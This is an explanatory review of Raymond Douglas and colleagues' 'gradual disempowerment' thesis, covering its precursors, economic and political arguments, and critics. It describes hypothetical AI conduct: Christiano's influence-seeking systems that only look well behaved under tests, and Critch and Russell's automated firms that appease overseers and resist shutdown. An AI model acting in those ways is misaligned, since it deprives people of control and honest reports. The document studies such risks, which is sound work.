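# Raymond Douglas on gradual disempowerment and structural AI risk

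## Who Raymond Douglas is and which earlier ideas he built on

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Raymond Douglas, a researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in Prague, is one of six authors who set out the idea in a January 2025 paper. They argue that economies, cultures and states have stayed reasonably good for people only because they could not run without people, and that AI could remove this dependence piece by piece until people can no longer steer their societies.

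Douglas describes his subject as agency and optimisation in his profile on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety writing first appears, and says he is also interested in "how society is going to work once the ais are everywhere". He gave his affiliation on the 2025 paper as Telic Research. His posts since then range from the theory of optimisation to a series of roundups on gradual disempowerment. In comments on the forum, he recommends two finance writers, Byrne Hobart and Matt Levine, as guides to AI because they explain incentives. His example is the question of why Amazon treats its customers well despite being close to a monopoly, and what that might imply about AI. He calls himself "generally leftish", but he thinks many of the main questions about a world with advanced AI are closer to the concerns of the right, above all how to keep liberty in the face of overwhelming power. When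 another user dismissed democratic oversight as too hard to achieve, Douglas agreed that it was difficult but would not give up on it. He wrote that he would prefer a brief near-dictatorship to catastrophe, but would also accept a somewhat higher risk of catastrophe to avoid such a dictatorship. His co-authors do not necessarily share these views.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) released *Gradual Disempowerment* as a preprint on 28 January 2025 and posted it to LessWrong two days later. Its six authors are Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Study warns*, described Kulveit and Douglas as the team's leaders. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper as a good statement of something he had been trying to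 say "with little success", and added that every remedy he knew of seemed horrible. The team published a conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It is a position paper, a format in which researchers argue for a view and need not report an experiment.

The idea then spread further than those in most position papers. In August 2025 Robert Wiblin recorded a long interview about it with Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Duvenaud put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, which is his own estimate, not the paper's. On 19 October 2026 the reporter Shaun Raviv brought the subject to a general audience in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may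 be the hardest to stop*, quoting a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

### Four terms

In most writing on AI, alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Douglas and his co-authors also apply the word to societal systems, which are large systems, such as the economy, culture or the state, that people shape and that shape their lives. An economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want.

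Structural risk is harm that comes from incentives and from how institutions interact, rather than from a single bad actor or faulty machine. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) describe a similar idea, which they call "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though no one company had caused the crash. People intervened and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this might not always be possible.

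Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the intellectual work that people do. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes her version of this definition from Toby Ord. She points out that Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, although the definition doesn't require one. A loss spread over decades would qualify if nobody could undo it, and Douglas's argument depends on this wider reading.

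### Earlier accounts of slow failure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early account of such a loss in *What failure looks like* (2019). It describes two ways things could go wrong other than the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers.

One of Christiano's scenarios starts from the fact that machine learning finds what works by trial and error, so it is strong wherever success is easy to measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no such test for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote. Christiano expected the gap between these two kinds of task to widen as AI improves, and institutions already favour the measurable kind. Police forces would bring down reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors would own more and more on paper, while their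 advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was having an effect. People would fix the worst failures until the fixes became too complex for human reasoning, and then automate that work too, again with a measurable target. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a point at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

The other failure Christiano described starts in training, which keeps whatever decision rules score well. A system that seeks to expand its influence will also score well, because performing well gets it used more widely. Christiano called these "greedy" patterns and compared them to companies obsessed with growth. They are hard to weed out, since a test for good behaviour also rewards systems that only look well behaved. In his story they stay useful and harmless until a shock, such as a war or a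 cyberattack, sets off a chain of automation failures from which people cannot recover. He did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default. One reader objected that the gentle wording hid the role of force, because by that stage any effective army would be robotic and AI systems in conflict with people could simply take over.

Christiano meant both stories to describe the most important problems if researchers fail at "intent alignment", roughly the task of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He left open what would happen if they succeeded.

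Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, came nearer to that case. Krueger later co-wrote the 2025 paper with five others. Much safety research pictured one person instructing one machine, and Critch and Krueger questioned whether this was adequate when many people and many AI systems will act at once. The last of the twenty-nine research directions they reviewed was "human-compatible equilibria". Their sources of risk included the economic displacement of humans and "human enfeeblement", the loss of people's own abilities as machines take over. They classed both as hazardous social conditions, in a separate tier from the main danger, the release of a misaligned AI that humanity could not stop. The 2025 paper treats displacement as the main danger.

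Critch then worked out with the computer scientist Stuart Russell how displacement could kill people. They tell the story of a "production web", in which each step looks harmless at the time.

1. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends better business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and they automate most of their own jobs. Another product automates engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
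2. Within a few years software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Productivity soars and the quality of life rises in almost every country. Many laid-off workers receive severance generous enough to retire on. Companies that keep human staff out of principle lose on price and close.
3. Automated companies prefer to deal with one another, because such deals go faster. Firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing come to supply everything that the others need. The loop closes, and production can go on with no human input.
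4. These companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which their software picked up by imitating human executives. Auditors find no paper trail that they can read. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or only appease them.
5. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot shut it down safely. It uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The best ending is a shutdown followed by decades of hardship and possibly famine. The worst is extinction.

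The third step matters most. Companies have a reason to keep people alive and well only until the loop closes, because until then people work for them and buy from them. Critch and Russell compare humanity's position to that of ants that feed on an acacia tree, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the tree. They also point to the oil industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate. The story is fiction, and Critch and Russell present its ending as only one possibility. It shows that the steps fit together, but not how likely they are.

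Critch (2024) later put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover of control to AI at 50%, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, he confirmed that this is in addition to a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first AGI systems, for a total of 85%. These are personal forecasts with no published model behind them, so they are only as credible as Critch's judgement.

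Critch's reasoning is more useful than the figure. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy that no longer serves humans, an attitude he called "successionism", and he based this partly on conversations with hundreds of AI developers. He argued that obedient AI would not help, since it would obey successionists too. He proposed building up industries that exist only to serve people, starting with healthcare, so that they could lobby for human interests. A reader asked how such lobbying could last once people had no economic, political or military power behind it. Critch conceded that it could not, and said people must keep some of that power to survive. His reply does not explain how they would keep it.

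Kasirzadeh came to the idea of slow catastrophe from a different literature. Researchers had long treated existential risk as separate from the "social" risks of AI, such as misinformation, discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argued that social risks can grow into existential ones. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms interact and wear down institutions, markets and public trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

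### What the 2025 paper added

Earlier work had therefore supplied most of the ideas that Douglas and his co-authors used, but not an explanation of why large institutions serve people as well as they do now. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues name two sources. People exert some influence on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting (explicit alignment). They have further influence because institutions cannot run without their work, thought and cooperation (implicit alignment). The second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but even the worst of them depended on people, and according to the paper, systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove that dependence, and with it the limit on how badly institutions can treat people.

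This argument relies on different conditions from the earlier accounts. Christiano assumed that AI systems fail to do what their operators intend. Kulveit and colleagues hold that solving that problem is "not sufficient", because an operator with perfectly obedient AI still has a reason to replace people with it. Critch's account needed a minority willing to see humanity replaced, but here ordinary managers and officials under ordinary pressure are enough. Kasirzadeh described societies that grow fragile and break, whereas an economy that had stopped needing people might keep growing, which would make the problem harder to notice.

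Competition is a large part of the argument, since those who refuse to replace people lose out to those who agree. But companies and states competed hard throughout the industrial age, and for much of that time competition gave them reasons to want more workers, soldiers and taxpayers. "Gradual Disempowerment" adds a claim about what happens when winning no longer requires people. It also claims that the losses spread. A company that profits from automation can spend the proceeds on shaping laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have protected human work. Christiano's greedy patterns also fit the 2025 argument poorly, because it works "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems.

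The paper's claim about dependence is its most original and its hardest to test, because no modern economy or state has yet run without human work.

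## How AI could make the economy, culture and the state need people less

Douglas summarised the thesis to the journalist Leighton Woodhouse for the article *The Slow Way*: "If AI gets capable enough, there won't be anything that only humans can do." In that case, he said, much of what makes civilisation work, and makes it good for people, would "go completely out the window". This could happen even if people were still able to do useful work, as long as AI could replace them.

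Kulveit and colleagues set the argument out in six claims:

1. Societal systems such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well today, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way by acting on purpose (explicit alignment) and, without trying, by supplying the work and thought that the systems run on (implicit alignment).
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
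4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can worsen failures in the others.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

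The third claim describes what follows if AI replaces people, and separate arguments about competition and cost support the view that it will. The fourth claim does not depend on AI replacing people. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know it is clickbait, but a channel that switches to long educational videos loses its audience. Giving every video maker a perfectly obedient AI would not change what the market pays for.

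Coffee shows how implicit alignment works. Customers can buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all do their jobs, mostly for their own benefit. Customers have money to spend mainly because they do useful work too. The economy supplies coffee to people who like it without anyone having to intend that result.

The two kinds of influence overlap more than the six claims suggest. A strike is deliberate, but it hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the business needs the customers' money. Voting is the hardest case for the argument because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, but an election result still takes effect only if officials and soldiers honour it.

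### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and pay for labour at about 60%, a share they describe as "remarkably stable" for over a century. On these figures, people do most of the buying and receive most of the income from production.

Labour's share now looks less stable. In US businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) to 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). This series doesn't cover the whole economy, so the gap between 60% and 52.8% is not itself a fall. Most of the drop since 2000 had happened by about 2010, long before today's AI systems, so AI cannot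 be its main cause.

Several pressures could push businesses to replace people with AI. The most obvious is competition, as in Critch and Russell's production web scenario, because human oversight slows a company down. AI is also easier to scale. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while using AI brings few equivalent costs.

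The last pressure, falling investment in human skills, could begin before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and companies that cannot find translators will have to buy AI. This pressure is probably weaker than the other three, because a shortage would also raise translators' pay and draw some people back.

Many economists would reply that people will always find work at some wage. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even if machines do everything better, it can be profitable to use each machine where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks it fails in practice, because employing people carries costs besides their wages. Businesses would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and he expects a future hospital to regard a human surgeon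 much the same way. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that AI might eventually do a person's job for less than the cost of feeding that person, in which case the wage guaranteed by comparative advantage would be too low to live on.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model how wages could change during that transition. They break all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines become able to do tasks that need more computation. The tasks complement one another, like the steps in building a car, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Early automation therefore raises wages, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also frees workers, who move into those remaining tasks. Eventually there are too many workers for them, and some have to do work that machines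 can also do. Everyone's wage then falls to the cost of getting the same output from a machine.

In the model, wages hit this floor when capital per worker is no higher than Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and 60.8% of tasks automated. The threshold is then 0.608/0.392, or about 1.6, which is well below 4.6, so labour is scarce and wages are high. If nobody added any capital, wages would reach the floor once machines could do about 82% of tasks, since 0.82/0.18 is about 4.6. Only people could still do the other 18%, yet on Korinek and Suh's other settings they would earn roughly a third of their starting wage.

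In reality people do add capital, and more machines make workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Machines master every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
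| Machines master every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Kulveit and colleagues base their graph of wages on the 20-year scenario. Korinek and Suh's model makes a collapse in wages plausible only if machines eventually master everything people can do, or if automation outpaces investment. The speed of automation is an assumption in the model. Korinek and Suh also find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, and that shortages of land or minerals would make the outlook worse.

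The model leaves out the question of who owns the capital, which matters more for Douglas's argument. In its main version, a single household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so its total income soars even as its wages collapse. Real workers own very unequal amounts of capital, and many own almost none.

An example with invented numbers shows what difference ownership makes. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60% of it to workers, who own no capital. Later it produces 1,000 and pays them 6%. The government taxes all income at a flat 30%.

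| | Before | After, workers own no capital | After, workers own half the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Workers' income from capital | 0 | 0 | 470 |
| Workers' share of all income | 60% | 6% | 53% |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 60% | 6% | 6% |

Workers without capital still earn 60, and if AI makes manufactured goods cheaper, they can buy more of them than before. But everyone else's income has risen from 40 to 940. The amount of land does not grow with output, so if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on it, the workers' share of land falls from 60% to 6%. The same would happen with energy if its supply could not keep up. The workers still pay 18 in tax, but this has gone from most of the government's revenue to a small part of it.

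Owning half the capital makes the workers far richer and preserves much of their buying power. It does not restore their bargaining power as workers, because they would receive the 470 whether or not they worked. They would keep receiving that income only as long as the law protected their property.

For workers without capital, relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. They might live on investments or government payments while most of the economy builds computing infrastructure for purposes that have little to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or supply chains for the goods humans use might decay because few customers could pay. This could happen even while entertainment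 is nearly free.

Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period first, with people in "luxury apartments" while the machine economy grows around them. The danger would come when that economy had doubled often enough to run short of something basic. He says property taxes already push older people out of houses larger than they need, and a similar tax could one day push people off land that machines could use more productively. He calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and says he has no decisive argument that people would lose everything.

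### The state

In the illustration, most of the government's revenue no longer comes from wages. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' wages has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became responsive partly because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

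A ruler also depends on the population for soldiers and police, and cannot treat people too badly because those forces may refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would remove this check. Duvenaud says that in a coup today, someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, and people phone soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. With a robot army, power would belong to whoever held the administrator's password. Better surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew.

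States also need people to write, interpret and enforce the law. Officials use discretion when they apply a rule, and citizens can question them about how they used it. If AI systems drafted most legislation and decided most cases, the law could become too complex for anyone to follow without AI help. Elections might continue and public services might even improve, while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass. Kulveit and colleagues regard that as relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, a state would treat its own people as a threat to manage.

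Of the three, the security forces matter most, because even the harshest governments have needed people to carry out their orders. Duvenaud says that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," but being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. He gives the example of North Korea, where people have almost no say although the state depends on their labour. Woodhouse notes that slave owners fed their slaves because they needed them, which shows how little being needed can guarantee. Duvenaud's fuller explanation is that Western states granted freedom and private property because these were the best way to achieve growth. The argument therefore depends on states having needed people and on free, educated people having been more productive than oppressed ones. AI could remove the economic advantage of freedom while states still needed people.

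Kulveit and colleagues' closest real-world comparison is with rentier states, which get their income mainly from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax have less leverage over them. Woodhouse writes that governments like these become autocratic, and gives Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as examples. But Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, and Venezuela was an oil-funded democracy for about four decades from 1958.

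Norway is the clearest case against the comparison. It was already a stable democracy with a working tax system when oil companies made their first big find in its waters in 1969. It has remained one, and its government saves most of the oil money in a public investment fund. Its example shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they come first, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies now. But Norway still needs its citizens to pay most of the taxes, staff the police and the courts, and run the oil industry. Its example doesn't show that a democracy could survive without needing its citizens for anything.

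Norway also faced no rival that grew stronger by giving up democracy. Morgan MacInnes and co-authors examine that harder case in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). Kulveit and colleagues quote their view that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". In their view, a seemingly useful invention can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive. Democracies spread in the industrial age partly because they were good at producing wealth and armies. If AI let a state have both without educated, cooperative citizens, even a country that wanted to keep its citizens powerful might fall behind.

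Farming is a precedent for a technology that spreads despite making many people worse off. Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell in the long period between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In his view, a new technology "merely opens the door", and military and economic competition forces everyone to adopt it. But competition would favour states that exclude their citizens only if including them became a real handicap, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

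### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas, customs and beliefs as spreading and competing a little like organisms. Until now, these have needed human hosts, which limited how harmful they could become, because an idea that ruins the group holding it tends to disappear with the group. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex and did not last.

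AI systems can now produce ideas, pass them on and choose which ones people see. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. People found that a short prompt could produce similar behaviour in a model from another company. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour, so deliberate human control still worked. But the personality spread partly because AI systems could reproduce it easily.

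Relative disempowerment in culture might resemble the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose traditional art is more elaborate and more widely shared than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, harmful ideologies could spread among AI systems without needing human hosts. This is the most speculative of the three arguments. The need for human hosts has always been a loose limit, since destructive ideologies have killed millions of people before collapsing. And as long as people pay for and maintain AI systems, ideas that spread among those systems still depend on people indirectly.

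### The labour market in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by heavy investment in AI. The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers were running out of people to hire.

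The third claim applies only once AI is replacing people on a large scale. These figures don't measure how much of the work AI does, but they give some indication of whether that is already happening. Unemployment of 4% is strong evidence that it is not, at least across the whole economy. The shrinking labour force is harder to interpret, because people also leave it to retire or study. The record-low labour share fits the argument better, but the decline began long before AI could do office work.

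They also cannot show which of Korinek and Suh's scenarios the country is in, because wages rise at first even in the scenario where wages collapse within 20 years. And they do not test the claims that set Douglas and his co-authors apart, namely that institutions would treat people worse once they stopped needing them and that the damage would spread from one system to the next.

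## Whether societies would correct the drift: the main objections and replies

### Checks between the systems

Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that if one societal system began to serve people badly, the others might correct it, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. They reply that loss of human influence in one system speeds its loss in the others, which they call mutual reinforcement, and they give three reasons to expect this.

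One reply is that harmful influence can spread between systems as easily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking. Companies enriched by automation could do the same, and their AI systems might find ways to exert influence that human lobbyists would miss.

But tobacco is also an example of correction. Smoking fell from over 40% of US adults in the mid-1960s to about 12% in the early 2020s, as doctors, courts and legislators turned against the industry. The change took decades and came from institutions run by people the industry had no way to replace with machines, although it could lobby them.

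Another reason is that rescuing one system can put more strain on another. Kulveit and colleagues' main example is a state that taxes AI profits and pays the money to citizens who can no longer earn a living. The invented economy from the previous section shows how this changes bargaining power. After automation, its government collects 300 in tax, of which workers without capital pay 18 from wages of 60. If the government then gives these workers 240, they have 282 to live on instead of 42, as intended. But they would lose 85% of their income if the government stopped the payments, and could cut its revenue by only 6% if they all refused to pay tax. Before automation, the government relied mostly on their taxes and they did not depend on its payments.

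Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens in this position would become something like full-time activists, because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. They might also have to compete for sympathy with virtual beings that seem more deserving, millions of which could perhaps run on the resources that support one "legacy human".

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the claim that political representation depends on paying taxes. They live largely on state payments, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Even Mowshowitz, who agrees with the paper's overall argument, doubts that taxation matters so much for representation. He puts more weight on people's ability to withdraw their work or rebel. But pensioners have the support of workers who expect to retire one day, and some of those workers staff the courts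 and police that uphold elections. Voters would lose that support if everyone lived on state payments and machines did the policing.

The same problem arises when people try to protect culture. A state that regulates AI-made culture gains power over what its citizens see and hear. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would limit that power, but it would also leave the state more exposed to the effects of AI-made culture on citizens' opinions.

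The last reason is that similar incentives act on every system at once. Companies resist rules that would reduce their future profits, states compete for strategic advantage, and some people with AI partners want society to accept such relationships. Nobody has to plan the drift for it to happen. This is the most important of the three reasons because the other two show only that checks can fail. A healthy state could make up for a failing economy, but not if the same pressures were weakening both.

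### Ownership and obedient AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a post he wrote alone in May 2025, Douglas lists the main counterarguments readers sent him. The first is the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy their rivals use and so keep their share of influence. He compares this to investing in an index fund, which buys a small piece of every large company. Someone who owns 1% of everything and reinvests the returns still owns 1% after the economy grows a thousandfold.

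Tom Davidson (2025) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. Davidson is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he argues that humans will own the machines by default and so will still receive income. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could make more copies of them until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%.

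An invented example shows how much people's share of capital depends on saving and tax. Suppose AI systems are allowed to own assets and start with a tenth of the world's capital, and people own the rest. All capital earns 20% a year. The AI systems reinvest all their returns, but people spend a quarter of theirs. People's share falls to half after about 52 years, although by then people are more than a thousand times richer than at the start. If the government instead takes half of the AI systems' returns and gives the money to people, the human share rises.

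Even the version without the tax looks comfortable, unless land or energy runs short, but it assumes that people and AI systems earn the same returns. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper, Ian Turner asked why anyone would expect this, since very capable AI should be better at managing capital. Davidson answers that people can let AI manage their money too, with no supervision at all, so competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own it. Mowshowitz considers much the same arrangement and sees a loss of control, because owners would have to hand over every important decision or fall behind those who did. Both descriptions could be accurate. An owner who never intervenes is safe only if the AI serves the owner's interests, and an owner who cannot follow its decisions would struggle to check whether it does.

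Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud made the same point in his interview with Wiblin, adding that kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

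One reply is that the aristocrats held too much land and too few factories, a mistake that an index fund is designed to avoid. But an index fund can only buy companies that sell shares to the public. On Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* in March 2026, the economist Phil Trammell discussed how the best returns are moving into private hands and already concentrating wealth. An index fund also doesn't help people who have almost nothing to invest.

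All these arguments assume that the law will keep protecting human property. Douglas expects that, by default, it will not do so in a way that preserves human influence, though he doesn't give his reasons in the post. He complains that many economic models take property rights for granted, and he asks researchers to study when such rights have broken down.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, defended the opposite view in his exchange with Turner. He argued that any individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people do not fear that everyone else will rob them, because the law protects them. Turner answered that chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their forests. The two comparisons differ in that a person's neighbours uphold the law partly because it protects them too, whereas humans had no such reason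 to respect the claims of chimpanzees.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property. He argues that they would then be reluctant to do anything that made property less secure, such as stealing from people. But owners do not always defend everyone's property. Governments in North America, for example, enforced settlers' land titles while taking land from Indigenous peoples. Assadi's plan would also weaken Davidson's case, which is strongest when AI systems own nothing. The plan might make theft less likely while allowing the human share of wealth to shrink legally.

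Some readers of Mowshowitz's post thought that obedient AI would solve the problem more directly. One compared an AI that fully accepts correction to a prosthetic leg, which becomes part of its user, rather than a sedan chair, which others carry, and argued that if everyone had such an AI, nobody would really have handed over control. One of the paper's six authors replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might invent cleverer ways to commit their states to threats. The author was unsure which, and said the answer depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together. Researchers could start to test this question, which matters more than whether any single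 AI obeys its owner.

Davidson thinks cooperation would be fairly easy for the people at the top. He cannot see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them. They are few and would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to sustain. He therefore expects AI to concentrate power in a small group rather than take it from everyone. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but in his scenario people outside that group would still lose power.

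### Noticing in time

Forethought interviewed Douglas in September 2025 for a *ForeCast* episode titled "Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?" In an online discussion of Forethought's launch, one staff member was not convinced that people would fail to foresee and prevent the bad scenarios, but said that some colleagues were quite worried.

Davidson goes further and suggests leaving most of the work for later. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but a slow loss of influence would give people years to study the problem as it developed, with help from better AI. They would also all want to stop it if they were all losing out.

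Kulveit and colleagues say people might not act in time because rising prosperity could hide the loss, and because countries that limited AI could fall behind those that did not. Mowshowitz is happy to have aligned AI work on the problem if other plans fail, but he worries that people will do something irreversible first, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone.

Another of Mowshowitz's readers questioned whether an early start would help. The reader asked whether a small group in 1990 with a modest budget and little prestige, even if it had foreseen the fake news and democratic decline of around 2020, could have prevented problems that society failed to solve once everyone could see them.

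In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, they depend on it, as happened with fossil fuels. Davidson is probably right that researchers will understand gradual disempowerment much better in ten years, but Douglas's argument implies that people will have less power to act on that knowledge. Waiting makes sense only if understanding grows faster than influence declines, and nobody has measured either rate.

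### How well specified the mechanism is

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out much of what drives social change. He examines the 2025 paper together with Kasirzadeh's work. His main charge against both is technological determinism, the tendency to treat technology as the force that shapes history and people as bystanders. He objects that every feedback loop they describe makes matters worse, and that they leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that limits it.

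Jedlička expects such responses to begin with how people interpret AI, whether or not they are right. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. In the same way, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise even if bad management was the cause. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it. Personal relationships with AI could add to both camps, since some people will grow attached to AI companions and others will resent machines that seem to limit their freedom.

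Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent". The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. Early decisions can also shape a technology for generations, as when Britain settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law in 1846. He therefore expects countries to take different paths.

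His own proposal is the "social singularity", in which people's expectations of superhuman AI set off a social upheaval before the technology exists. Such an upheaval could slow, redirect or stop AI development. A widely believed warning about gradual disempowerment might therefore help to prevent it.

The charge of determinism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and propose remedies. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised revolt beyond suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it, which is a gap in an argument about how people lose power.

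Jedlička's historical examples are less reassuring than they seem. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811, lost after the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but the studios still needed writers. Both cases fit the view that resistance works best while the other side depends on the people resisting, so the timing of a revolt would matter a great deal. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and he warns against assuming that humanity will always escape such traps just because it has so far.

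Other critics find the argument unclear. One commenter on Douglas's research post said they could not form a model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense and matched the paper's claims. Davidson asks exactly which incentives would lead people to do something as harmful as no longer growing food, and how strong those incentives would be.

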